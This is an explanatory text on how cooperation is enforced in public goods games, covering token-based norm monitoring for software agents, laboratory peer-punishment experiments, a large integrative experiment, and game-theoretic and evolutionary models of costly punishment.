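In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) designed a scheme that needs neither fines nor outside money. In their example, software agents post content to a website, and the content must follow certain rules. Posting costs one token, and tokens have no other use. An agent whose stock runs low volunteers to check other agents' posts, and the system picks one volunteer at random for each post. The monitor earns tokens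 only by finding a violation. If one post in five breaks the rules, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the price of a post. The posting fee goes to a random agent, and another random agent pays the reward, which keeps the number of tokens constant. Monitors cannot profit from inventing violations, because each report must include evidence that anyone can verify.

Monitors check every post and catch every violation when violations are accidental, but they cannot catch them all when violations are deliberate. If they did, nobody would attempt a violation, so monitors would earn nothing and stop checking, and violations would become worthwhile again.

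The solution is to tolerate a small, chosen rate of violation. Suppose a bad post is worth 2 to its author and an acceptable one 1. If the system checks half of all posts once their content is fixed, a bad post earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so both kinds are worth 1 on average. The designer picks a target, say one violation per hundred posts, and pays 100 tokens for each violation found. The system checks more often when violations rise above the target and less often when they fall below it. Alechina and colleagues prove that this is very nearly an equilibrium when there are many patient agents. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled quickly.

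The equilibrium is delicate, however. Agents are indifferent between good and bad posts, so none has a reason to break the rules at exactly the target rate. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody volunteers to check posts. Groups of agents could approve each other's violations, but monitors are selected at random, so a small group is unlikely to supply its own. If groups are large, the system can require several monitors to agree.

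This scheme depends on violations being provable. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, consider cases such as Wikipedia edits, where honest judges can disagree. A committee of volunteers votes on each post and accepts it only if a majority approves. If each member is wrong 10 percent of the time, a committee of ten accepts fewer than 0.05 percent of bad posts. Since a tie counts as a rejection, it also rejects about 0.16 percent of good ones. If five members vote first, and five more vote only when fewer than four of the first five agree, the average committee shrinks to about 5.5 members and still accepts only about 0.05 percent of bad posts.

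Because there is no proof to reward, the system bases payments on whether a member's vote agrees with the committee majority. A member who votes against a post with the majority receives tokens from its author. A member who disagrees with the majority, whichever way they voted, pays the author one token. Voting for a post with the majority earns nothing. The reward is set so that a member who always votes the same way without looking loses tokens on average, while one who checks honestly gains. Accidental violations keep generating rewards, so monitors have a reason to work even when nobody breaks the rules on purpose. The system therefore no longer has to tolerate deliberate violations.

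A well-known weakness of paying members for agreement is that they can agree without checking. If all the others approve everything, a member who checks spends effort and pays a token for each dissenting vote. Alechina and colleagues expect honest checking to prevail because most members want the rules upheld, but self-interested agents have no such wish.

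## Punishment by fellow players in the laboratory

Under peer punishment, players can spend their own tokens to reduce another player's payoff. In experiments, people reliably punish free riders. Contributions usually rise, but the group often ends up poorer than it would without punishment. Selfish players who know when the game ends should never punish. In the last round, punishing costs tokens and cannot improve anyone's later behaviour, so nobody would punish, and free riders who foresee this would contribute nothing. By backward induction, the same holds in every earlier round.

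### The first experiments

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (*Covenants with and without a Sword*, 1992) tested peer punishment in a game where players harm the group by taking too much from a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, instead of giving too little to a common pot. Each player divided 25 tokens between the resource and a safe option with a fixed return. Heavy use lowered the resource's yield for everyone. Ostrom (*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, 1998) reports that players who could neither talk nor punish ended at −3 percent of the maximum available return.

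The experimenters then let players pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Players did so often, especially when the fee was low relative to the fine. Most fines fell on the heaviest users. A few came from players who had been fined and retaliated against light users they suspected of fining them. Returns rose to 39 percent of the maximum, but the fees and fines cancelled the gain.

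Groups did much better when they held a single discussion before the punishment rounds, reaching 85 percent of the maximum, or 69 percent after fees and fines. The experimenters also invited experienced players back to write their own rules. Four of six groups agreed on how heavily to use the resource and how large the fines should be. They reached 93 percent of the maximum and broke their agreements only 4 percent of the time. The two groups that made no agreement reached 56 percent and defected 42 percent of the time. Because the groups chose whether to make an agreement, the four that did may have been more cooperative to begin with.

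These players stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations, so even a selfish one might have gained from punishing. Fehr and Gächter removed those incentives by fixing the number of rounds in advance and shuffling the order of contributions on the screen so that nobody could follow another player from one round to the next. In some sessions, they also regrouped the players every round.

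Their game adds a second stage to the running example. After seeing the others' contributions, a player could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point cut the target's income for that round by 10 percent. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44 tokens, so each point takes away 4.4. If every contributor assigns one point, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens, slightly more than the 12 gained by not contributing, and each contributor pays only one token.

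Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were much higher with punishment:

| | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round, 82.5 percent of players in fixed groups gave everything they had, although selfish groupmates would have had no reason to punish them for giving less. Reshuffled groups never settled on a common level of contribution, and their final contributions ranged across the whole scale. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment halfway through a session and dropped as soon as they withdrew it.

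Players mostly punished those who contributed less than the others. In fixed groups, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, which cut their income by about two thirds. When these groups punished a player who had kept some tokens, that player contributed more in the next round 89 percent of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens. In reshuffled groups, punished players did so 78 percent of the time, by an average of 3.8 tokens, even though most of their next partners were new.

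In a 2002 experiment, Fehr and Gächter again regrouped players every round and set a simpler price, with each token spent on punishment taking three from the target. Many later experimenters copied this rate. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook summary, shows contributions rising from round to round when players could punish and falling when they could not. Elster (2005) explains that Fehr and Gächter called such punishment altruistic because when A pays to punish B, the benefit goes to C, who meets a more cooperative B in a later round. Fehr and Gächter attributed A's willingness to pay to anger at free riders.

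### What punishment costs the group

Higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings. With a multiplier of 1.6, each extra token in the pot adds 0.6 to the group's total, whereas spending one token to take three from a free rider removes four. If a token spent on punishment takes $k$ tokens from its target, punishment pays for itself only when that token brings in at least

$$\frac{1+k}{r-1}$$

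extra tokens of contributions. At the usual rate of three to one, this comes to 6.7.

A group can most easily reach that figure if a few early punishments keep contributions high for a long time. Fehr and Gächter saw this in their fixed groups, which earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds, more from the fourth round on, and about 20 percent more by the last round. Reshuffled groups earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds, and about 10 percent more at the end.

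Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Punishment raised contributions in both, but it raised earnings only in the long games, where the threat of punishment was eventually mostly enough to sustain contributions. The gain can be small even in long games. In Ambrus and Greiner's 50-round games with an accurate record of contributions, ordinary punishment raised earnings by less than a token a round.

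Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann (2008) varied the impact-to-cost ratio, $k$ in the formula, from 1 to 4 and found that contributions rose steadily with it. At low ratios, punishment did not stop the usual decline in contributions and left groups worse off, but at high ratios players contributed nearly everything and earned more.

The running example helps explain why. At a ratio of 1, three contributors must each spend 4 tokens to take 12 from a free rider, and the group loses 24 tokens in total. At a ratio of 4, they each spend 1 token and the group loses 15.

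Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl (2008) also found that cooperation survived only when punishment cost the punisher little and took a lot from the punished player. But players earned the least under those conditions, because punishment destroyed more money than the additional contributions created.

### Punishing contributors and punishing back

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the ten-round game in 16 cities and found that players punished free riders and, in some places, also people who had given as much as the punisher or more, which is called antisocial punishment. It was most common in Muscat, Athens, Riyadh, Samara, Minsk, Istanbul, Seoul and Dnipropetrovsk, and much rarer in cities such as Boston, Melbourne, Nottingham and Copenhagen. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, players in Athens and Riyadh were contributing only about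 33 percent by the tenth round. Players in Boston, the most generous, took home more than 2.5 times as much money as players in Muscat, the least generous.

Like a supervisor's false positives, antisocial punishment weakens incentives by narrowing the gap between what free riders and contributors lose. Revenge explains part of it, since the players who received the most punishment were also the most likely to punish contributors. When punishers are anonymous, punished players naturally suspect high contributors. Fehr and Gächter, who saw a little antisocial punishment in Zurich, asked players about their motives and identified several besides revenge. Some players wanted to earn more than everyone else, some free riders expected contributors to punish them and punished first, and some very generous players thought that even above-average contributions were too low. Others may have made mistakes,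 which could only show up as punishment because the game offered no way to reward anyone.

The comparison between cities does not prove that antisocial punishment causes low cooperation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) describes such findings as only correlational, although it treats damage from antisocial punishment as one possible explanation. In its two-player experiment, antisocial punishment became more common when the researchers raised the proportion of cooperators. This makes it less likely that low cooperation causes antisocial punishment, and gives some support to the idea that antisocial punishment lowers cooperation.

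The effect of punishment depends on the structure of the game as well as the culture. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in Southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the standard game, antisocial punishment again reduced cooperation. In the other, the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received. Players punished less in this game than in the standard one, and they contributed substantially more and earned more than they did without punishment.

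*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants and found that punishment raised cooperation more in high-trust societies. Researchers had reasons to expect either result. Punishment might need trust to work, because people must count on each other both to contribute and to punish those who don't. Or it might matter most in low-trust societies, where people expect others to contribute only under pressure. If the finding is right, punishment is least effective in the societies that most need help cooperating. However, high-trust societies differ from others in many ways, and 18 societies are too few to separate the effect of trust from those other differences.

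In most of these experiments, players also did not learn who had punished them, so they could not retaliate. Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which punished players could punish back, and they did so after about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators then became less willing to punish free riders, and contributions collapsed. These groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

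Retaliation does not always have this effect. In another experiment, participants played the game twice. Retaliation made punishing selfish behaviour much more expensive and destroyed a lot of money, but it did not discourage people from punishing or cooperating the second time.

### One experiment with 360 versions of the game

Researchers have written more than 2,500 papers on punishment in these games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Most of the experiments varied one or two features and held the rest fixed. Such studies can show that game length and the impact-to-cost ratio each matter, but not which matters more or whether the effect of one depends on the other.

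Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, addressed this by varying 14 features at once. One was whether players could punish. These were the other 13:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| MPCR | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Cost of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
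| Coins a target loses per coin spent on punishment | 1 to 4 |
| Coins a target gains per coin spent on reward | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Contributions | any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where the coins start | with the player, or in the pot |
| Chat | on or off |
| Rewards | on or off |
| Others' earnings | visible or hidden |
| Identity of those who punish or reward | visible or hidden |
| Number of rounds | known or unknown |

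For each combination of features, the experimenters ran two conditions that differed only in whether players could punish each other. In a first wave, they spread 160 such pairs evenly over the possible combinations and ran each pair once. In a second wave, they checked the patterns they had found against new data by drawing 20 new combinations at random and running 8 to 12 games of each condition.

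Alsobay and colleagues compared these different games using a common scale for earnings, which they call normalized efficiency. A group scores 0 if it earns the same total as a group where nobody contributes, and 1 if it earns the same total as a group where everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes. In the running example these totals are 80 and 128 tokens, so a group with one free rider and no punishment, which earns 116, scores 0.75. Scores can fall below 0 when players contribute little and punish a lot.

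| | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalized efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalized efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions but, on average, destroyed more value than the added contributions created. The loss in the second wave was smaller and just short of statistical significance at the 5% level ($p = 0.056$).

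The effect of punishment varied widely between settings. In the first wave, it cut efficiency by 44 percent in some games, from 0.78 to 0.44, and raised it by 43 percent in others, from 0.56 to 0.80. These figures come from 20 clusters of similar games, because a single game per condition is too noisy to interpret alone. In the more precise second wave, the largest fall was similar, from 0.72 to 0.40, but the largest gain was smaller, at 29 percent, from 0.63 to 0.81.

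Even that range probably exaggerates the true one, because the most extreme of 20 noisy estimates are likely to be extreme partly by chance. The researchers estimate that only 34 to 37 percent of the variation in measured effects reflects real differences between settings, and the rest is sampling error. But if punishment had the same effect everywhere, the chance of seeing this much variation in both waves combined would be about 2 percent.

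#### Predicting when punishment helps

Alsobay and colleagues then tested whether the differences were predictable. They fitted several statistical models to the first wave and used them to predict efficiency with punishment in the second, based on the features of each game and the group's efficiency without punishment. The best model was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks unimportant effects towards zero, with interactions between pairs of features.

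The elastic net reached an $R^2$ of 0.53 on the new games, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the first-wave average. The researchers gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 members of the public. The academics' pooled forecast scored 0.02 and the public's 0.05, and none of the 553 individuals beat the model.

This does not show that specialists learned nothing from two decades of research, because only six of the 53 academics were recruited as authors of papers on public goods games. The rest came from a general pool of social scientists. The test covered only 20 settings, and the confidence interval for the gap between the model's error and the academics' error just includes zero. The model was also scored on predicting efficiency under punishment, not the change that punishment caused, so some of its success may come from knowing how the group did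 without punishment.

To see which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction error grew. It grew by 60 percent for communication, 18 percent for where the coins started, 11.5 percent for the number of rounds, and 4.6 percent for the option to reward others. Shuffling the impact-to-cost ratio made almost no difference.

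Chat consistently made punishment more beneficial. Players who can talk can agree on how much each should give, so everyone knows in advance what counts as free riding. They can also coordinate punishment, so several people don't all punish the same free rider while another escapes. Ostrom found much the same pattern decades earlier, when punishment wasted money without communication but brought a large gain after a single conversation.

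Several other features helped in some games and hurt in others. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could chat, and less beneficial when they could see each other's earnings. Starting the game with the coins in the pot made punishment more effective if players could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to withdraw all or nothing.

#### What this changes in the older findings

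The result on game length partly conflicts with the 10-round and 50-round games of Gächter, Renner and Sefton, in which punishment paid off over time even though players could not talk. The two results are compatible if groups that cannot talk need more than 30 rounds to recover the early costs of punishment. The new experiment cannot test this because its longest game lasted 30 rounds.

The result on the impact-to-cost ratio is harder to reconcile with Nikiforakis and Normann and with Egas and Riedl, who both found that the ratio determined whether cooperation survived. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the mechanics of punishment, or that their model may have fitted quirks of the first wave and missed the ratio's real effect.

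Players who could not punish already gave 73 percent of their endowments, which may also help explain the finding, because a stronger punishment had fewer free riders to convert than in games where contributions collapse. A higher ratio also raises welfare by deterring more free riding but lowers it by destroying more earnings whenever players punish. If these effects roughly cancel across many settings, the ratio will appear not to predict welfare even though it strongly affects deterrence. The finding does not change the deterrence condition for selfish players.

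All participants came from two online recruitment platforms, so the experiment could not measure differences between societies, which were large in the 16-city study. The design had no separate stage for counter-punishment, so players could retaliate only in a later round. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that these games differ greatly from real problems such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run an experiment of this kind in the setting concerned.

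### Peer punishment outside the laboratory

Francesco Guala (2012) made a more basic objection to this line of research. The experiments show that people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the means, but not that such punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. Guala found little evidence that individuals in those communities punish free riders on their own initiative at substantial loss to themselves. People there more often rely on gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which demand little of the people who use them, or on punishment that the community organizes together.

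In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, players who could talk before every round but could not fine each other broke their agreements only 5 percent of the time when each had 10 tokens. The rate was 13 percent when each had 25 tokens, which made cheating more tempting. Players never learned who had cheated, but complaining aloud about the unknown cheater was often enough to get that person to keep the agreement again.

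Some researchers replied that people seldom have to carry out an effective threat, so punishment would be rare where it works. The argument is sound in theory, and Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups did most of their punishing in the early rounds. Critics answered that these researchers cannot count both the presence and the absence of punishment as evidence for their view.

When experimenters removed the threat of punishment, contributions fell at once. The nearest field equivalent in Ostrom is the nationalization of land and water in many developing countries in the 1950s and 1960s. Local users' rules lost their legal standing, the governments could not afford to monitor the resources themselves, and overuse often followed. However, those communities lost their entire system of rules, including the right to exclude outsiders, so the damage cannot be attributed to the loss of peer punishment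 alone.

The known links between laboratory behaviour and daily life mostly concern contributing. Brazilian shrimpers who gave more in a public goods game also cut larger holes in their fishing buckets, which let young shrimp escape and replenish the common stock. In Ethiopia, groups of herders with more conditional cooperators planted more trees. Neither finding refutes Guala's argument, because willingness to contribute is different from willingness to punish.

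Defenders also point to real cases of costly punishment. Among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, a man who behaves like a coward in battle may be beaten by his age-mates, including some whom his cowardice did not harm. The Walibri of Australia appoint someone to punish serious offences. Critics dispute how much such punishment costs those who carry it out, but neither community leaves the decision to individuals. The Turkana first confer on whether there has been a violation, which reduces the risk of punishing the wrong person, and the Walibri appoint others to protect the punisher from retaliation.

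## Why a self-interested agent would pay to punish

In the running example, a free rider among three full contributors gains 12 tokens by withholding. At the usual rate of 3 tokens removed per token spent, another player can cancel that gain by spending 4. If the free rider then contributes everything in the next round, each of the other three earns 8 tokens more, including the two who spent nothing on the penalty.

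One round of good behaviour therefore earns the punisher 8 tokens, twice the 4 spent on punishing, but every contributor would rather collect the 8 and let someone else spend the 4. Contributing to the pot while leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free riding. It arises because people who punish defectors provide a public good, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, and contributors who never punish can exploit them.

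Suppose the three contributors cannot talk, a single penalty of 12 reforms the free rider for one round, and each contributor punishes with probability $p$. Punishing always yields $8-4=4$ tokens. Holding back yields 8 if at least one of the others punishes and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good when there is a 50 percent chance that both of the others hold back, so $(1-p)^2=0.5$ and $p$ is about 0.29. All three then hold back 35 percent of the time, and the free rider goes unpunished. With ten contributors facing the same costs and gains, the figure is 46 percent. At other times, two or three contributors pay for a penalty that one could have imposed. The group would do better to agree on a single punisher, who would still come out ahead, but each contributor would prefer that someone else do it.

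This reasoning assumes that the same players meet again. In a single round, or when experimenters reshuffle the groups every round, the punisher gets nothing back for the 4 tokens.

Game theorists explain costly punishment by the value of future rounds with the same players. Evolutionary theorists don't assume that players calculate. They study which habits spread when successful people have more children or more imitators.

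### Repeated play

The simplest punishment in a repeated game is to stop contributing. Suppose everyone contributes until somebody withholds, and after that nobody ever contributes again. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. It can also stand for the probability that another round follows. A player who always contributes earns $re$ in every round. A player who withholds earns $e+\frac{r(n-1)}{n}e$ once and $e$ in every round after that. Contributing is at least as good when

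$$\frac{re}{1-\delta}\;\ge\; e+\frac{r(n-1)}{n}e+\frac{\delta e}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $(1-\delta)/e$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{n-r}{r(n-1)}$$

In the running example, the minimum discount factor is 2.4/4.8, or 0.5. Withholding gains a player 12 tokens now and loses 12 in every later round, since earnings drop from 32 to 20. If the game has an even chance of ending after each round, players can expect one more round on average, so the expected loss just equals the gain. In a group of 20 with the same multiplier, the discount factor must be at least 0.61. If the MPCR stays at 0.4 instead, the multiplier is 8 and a discount factor of 0.08 is enough.

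Carrying out the threat costs a selfish player nothing, because keeping everything is already the best choice when nobody else contributes. Second-order free riding is therefore not a problem here.

Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) proved a much more general result, a version of what game theorists call the folk theorem. They showed that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium with only credible threats can produce any payoffs possible in the game that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the group can reward and punish its members separately, which is possible in a public goods game.

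The theorem's weakness is that it allows so many outcomes. In the running example without a punishment stage, the others cannot hold a player below 20, because anyone can keep the whole endowment. Full cooperation, at 32 each, is therefore a possible equilibrium. Another is for three players to contribute everything in every round while the fourth never contributes, which pays them 24 each and the free rider 44. A contributor who stops gains 12 once and then loses 4 in every later round, so a discount factor of 0.75 is enough to keep the three contributing. Universal free riding is an equilibrium however patient the players are. Theory alone does not predict which of these a group will reach.

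Cooperation that depends on the threat of ending all contributions is also fragile. If each player withholds by accident once in 100 rounds, the first accident permanently ends cooperation after about 25 rounds on average in a group of four, and after five or six in a group of 20. The prospect of collapse makes the future worth less, which weakens everyone's reason to contribute now. Innocent players suffer as much as the offender because, as *When Punishment Pays* points out, players in a group of more than two cannot withhold cooperation from one defector without damaging cooperation with the rest. A collapsed group would also gain by agreeing to start again, so the threat does little to deter a free rider who expects it to do so.

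#### Punishing those who fail to punish

Players can keep cooperation from collapsing by directing penalties at the offender, but somebody has to pay for them. Dilip Abreu (1988) showed how a penal code can make paying worthwhile. The code assigns each player one punishment, which begins whenever that player departs from the prescribed behaviour, including by failing to punish someone else. Abreu proved that such a code can sustain any course of play that an equilibrium without randomizing can sustain.

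A code for the running example might require everyone to contribute 20 tokens and, whenever someone breaks a rule, require each of the other three to spend 2 tokens to take 6 from the offender. Withholding gains 12 tokens but loses 18 in the same round, so it is never profitable. A player who refuses to punish saves 2 tokens now but becomes the next offender and loses 18 in the following round. Refusing saves at most 4 tokens, when two players are due a penalty at once. A discount factor of about 0.22 is therefore enough to sustain the code, less than half of what the threat of collapse requires.

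The same rule covers players who fail to punish a non-punisher, players who fail to punish those players, and so on, so the group needs no extra rules. Mistakes also do much less damage. If one player withholds by accident, the group loses 12 tokens from the missing contribution and 24 from the punishment, and full cooperation resumes in the next round.

A penal code works only if everyone can see who punished whom, and most experiments hide this information. It deters a player who breaks the rules alone, but it may not deter two players who agree to break them together. It also fails when players know which round is the last, because nobody can penalize a refusal to punish in that round. By backward induction, the threat then fails in every earlier round too.

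A penal code can also enforce useless behaviour. For example, the same penalties could force every player to destroy half their tokens each round.

### Selection and imitation

In evolutionary models, individuals follow fixed strategies, and the strategies that earn more become more common. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modelled groups whose members interact repeatedly and can punish specific individuals. They found two ways that punishment can sustain cooperation.

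The first requires that one person gain more from the group's cooperation than it costs to coerce all the others single-handedly. A lone punisher in the running example would spend 12 tokens on penalizing three free riders and gain 24 in each round after they started contributing. In a group of 20 with the same multiplier, penalizing 19 free riders would cost about 117 tokens, nearly six times the endowment, and bring in 30 a round. Even where coercion is profitable, the other members gain just as much without paying. Henrich and Boyd, describing this result, note that punishment may spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency. The punishers end up living alongside people who contribute only after being punished.

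The second way relies on what Boyd and Richerson call moralistic strategies. A moralist contributes, punishes those who do not, and punishes those who fail to punish. If most people are moralists and the penalties are large enough, anyone who tries another strategy does worse. The logic is the same as in Abreu's penal codes, but nobody has to work it out. Moralists can stabilize any costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group, which is why Boyd and Richerson's title includes the words "anything else".

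*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested that idea with groups of four in a game where contributing reduced both the contributor's earnings and the group's. Players contributed more when they could punish each other, and so earned less. Punishment seems to have enforced a belief that people ought to contribute, even though contributing harmed the group.

Moralistic strategies also cannot explain their own origin, because a lone moralist in a population of free riders has to punish everybody.

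#### Copying the majority

Even where punishment is common, contributors who never punish may slowly replace those who do. Henrich and Boyd argue that a slight tendency to copy the majority can prevent this. When almost everyone contributes and punishes, a person who skips punishing saves very little, because there are few free riders to penalize. A person who fails to punish non-punishers saves even less, because non-punishers are also rare. The saving shrinks at each further level of punishment until the tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. Punishment then becomes stable at that level, which deters shirking at the level below, and so on down to contributing.

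This argument does not require people to be altruistic or to foresee anything, but it does require punishment to be common already. The same mechanism protects harmful norms just as effectively as useful ones.

#### Competition between groups

Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson (2003) added competition between groups. Within a group, a contributor always earns 12 tokens less than an unpunished free rider, however many free riders there are. A punisher also earns less than a contributor who never punishes, but that gap shrinks as free riding becomes rarer. A player who pays 4 tokens to penalize a free rider in one round out of 100 loses an average of 0.04 tokens a round. A small advantage for groups that contain punishers can make up for this loss, but not for the 12 tokens that a contributor loses relative to a free rider.

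In the simulations, people copied higher earners in their own group and sometimes learned from outsiders. Groups occasionally fought, and those with more contributors tended to win and replace the losers. Punishment combined with competition between groups sustained cooperation in much larger groups than competition alone.

The model relies on groups staying different from one another. If people often move between groups or readily copy outsiders, every group ends up with a similar mix of strategies, and competition between groups has little effect. The 0.04 figure also assumes that punishers have already nearly eliminated free riding. While free riders are common, punishers lose at least 4 tokens each round.

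Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argued in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that cooperation can evolve without competition between groups, and that second-order free riding looks insurmountable only because the standard models are unrealistic. In their simulations, punishers could penalize some free riders some of the time, penalized free riders could start contributing, and individuals belonged to several overlapping groups. Punishment evolved because it benefited individual punishers. The first two conditions resemble those in the calculation at the start of this section, where each contributor punished 29 percent of the time and gained because the free rider started contributing.

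### Opting out

Punishment can arise in a population that starts with no punishers if participation in the game is voluntary. In a model published in 2007, Christoph Hauert and colleagues let individuals stay out of the game for a small fixed payoff. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism and tests one of its assumptions.

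The model draws groups of five at random from a finite population. Contributing costs 1, and contributions are multiplied (by 3 in the main example) and shared among those who take part. For each defector, a punisher pays 0.3 to take 1 from that defector. Players occasionally try a new strategy at random, and otherwise tend to copy those who earn more.

If everyone contributes and nobody punishes, defectors earn more and take over. Everyone then earns zero, so staying out for a payoff of 1 is better. Once everyone stays out, two contributors who happen to meet earn 2 each, and contributing spreads again. Without punishment, this cycle would continue indefinitely.

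When everyone stays out, however, punishers do as well as ordinary contributors, because there are no defectors to punish. Sooner or later punishers rather than ordinary contributors take over, and the cycle stalls because a defector among four punishers gains 0.4 by withholding and loses 4 in penalties. Only ordinary contributors can replace the punishers, and only by chance, because both earn the same while nobody defects. That takes a long time, so the population consists of punishers 86 percent of the time. Without the option to stay out, a population that reaches full defection tends to remain there.

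In this model, punishers survive because they lose nothing when there is nobody to punish, not because punishing increases their payoffs. The model therefore explains how a habit of punishing could spread, but not why a self-interested agent would adopt it.

#### When absence affects the group

In Hauert's model, people who stay out have no effect on the public good. Song and colleagues point out that this is often false. Patients who pay for private health care reduce crowding in the public system, while an influential member who leaves a knowledge-sharing group takes expertise away.

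The payoff for staying out was first set at 1. If each absent player added 1 to the pot, punishers dominated the population at multipliers above about 1.4, compared with 2 when absence had no effect. If each absent player removed 1 from the pot, the multiplier had to exceed 3 for punishers to dominate. At a multiplier of exactly 3, the population consisted of non-participants 85 percent of the time and punishers only 13 percent of the time.

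Helpful absence can also eliminate punishment. Song and colleagues lowered the payoff for staying out to 0.5 and kept the multiplier at 3. When absence had no effect, punishers again prevailed 86 percent of the time. When each absent player added 1 to the pot, defectors took over. They shared in what the absent players added, so they had no reason to leave, and the cycle lost its step from defection to staying out. For groups of five, staying out beats defecting only if its payoff is at least about 0.6 times what each absent player adds to the pot.

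The payoff for staying out mattered most. Across thousands of randomly chosen settings, defectors almost always took over if staying out carried a loss. This suggests that the mechanism is unlikely to work where people would be worse off leaving, as with many real public goods, or can't leave at all, as with the climate.

#### When anyone can punish anyone

Hauert's model also assumes that only contributors can punish and only defectors can be punished. When David Rand and Martin Nowak let every type punish every other type, opting out no longer meaningfully increased cooperation. Julián García and Arne Traulsen later showed that cooperative punishers prevail if nobody can punish those who opt out.

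In *Reputation and punishment sustain cooperation in the optional public goods game*, Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021) reproduced Rand and Nowak's result and then added reputations. They simulated 1,000 agents in groups of five, with a multiplier of 3. Without punishment or reputation, agents contributed about 20 percent of the time, defected about 20 percent, and stayed out about half the time. When anyone could punish anyone, agents contributed and defected less often and stayed out more often.

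Podder and colleagues then let agents base their choices on the average reputation of their group. Contributors always had a good reputation, but the researchers varied how the population judged defectors and those who stayed out. If defectors had the worse reputation of the two, contributions rose to about 40 percent even without punishment. When agents could also punish, cooperation was high under every norm except the one that ranked staying out below defecting. Agents mostly avoided groups with bad reputations instead of paying to punish their members, and punishment of contributors almost vanished.

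Reputation reduces how often anyone has to punish, so it also reduces what second-order free riders can save. But in the model, everyone knows everyone else's reputation and no one misjudges an action. Murase's model of reputation, described earlier, gave much worse results when a quarter of the reputations were wrong.

### Punishing only in numbers

Real groups often avoid the cost of punishing alone by conferring first. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models this in groups of 18 that stay together for an average of 25 periods. At the start, individuals willing to punish send a costly signal. They punish defectors only if enough others have also signalled, so a lone punisher pays for the signal but does not try to punish the whole group. Free riders do not contribute at first, but they do after others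 punish them.

The second assumption is that several people can punish someone at a lower total cost than one person can. If a lone punisher would pay $k$, each of $m$ punishers pays $k/m^2$, so their total cost is $k/m$. Six punishers, for example, each pay $k/36$, for a total of $k/6$. The reasoning is that a greatly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone who attacks.

Suppose a punisher will act only if at least five others have signalled. In a group with exactly six punishers, punishment stops and cooperation collapses if any of them drops out, so paying is in each punisher's own interest. With fewer than six, the signals are wasted. With more than six, any one punisher could drop out, save the cost and still enjoy the cooperation. Punishers therefore gain from their strategy only in groups that just reach the threshold, and these groups must be common enough to make up for the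 losses elsewhere.

The population can settle into a stable mixture of punishers and others. In that mixture, the two types earn the same on average, so punishing is not altruistic, and the population earns more than it would without punishers.

In the running example, if a penalty went ahead only when all three contributors took part, each would pay 1.33 tokens and gain 8 when the free rider started contributing. Nobody could leave the cost to the others, because refusing would cancel the penalty. Pool punishment, in which players pay into a fund in advance, is another way to make everyone share the cost.

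The model does not fully explain how punishment gets started. When groups form at random and punishers are rare, a punisher usually finds no partners and wastes the signal, so a population without punishers remains stable. When the benefit of cooperating was twice its cost, punishers could persist only if each required at least three others before punishing. Higher thresholds made punishers more common in the end but required more of them at the start.

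Rare punishers could spread if group members were slightly related, at levels Boyd, Gintis and Bowles consider consistent with genetic data from hunter-gatherers. Relatives often share a strategy, so relatedness makes a rare punisher more likely to be grouped with other punishers. The result also depends heavily on the total cost of punishment falling as more members take part. If the total cost stays the same, punishers must be much more common before selection favours them.

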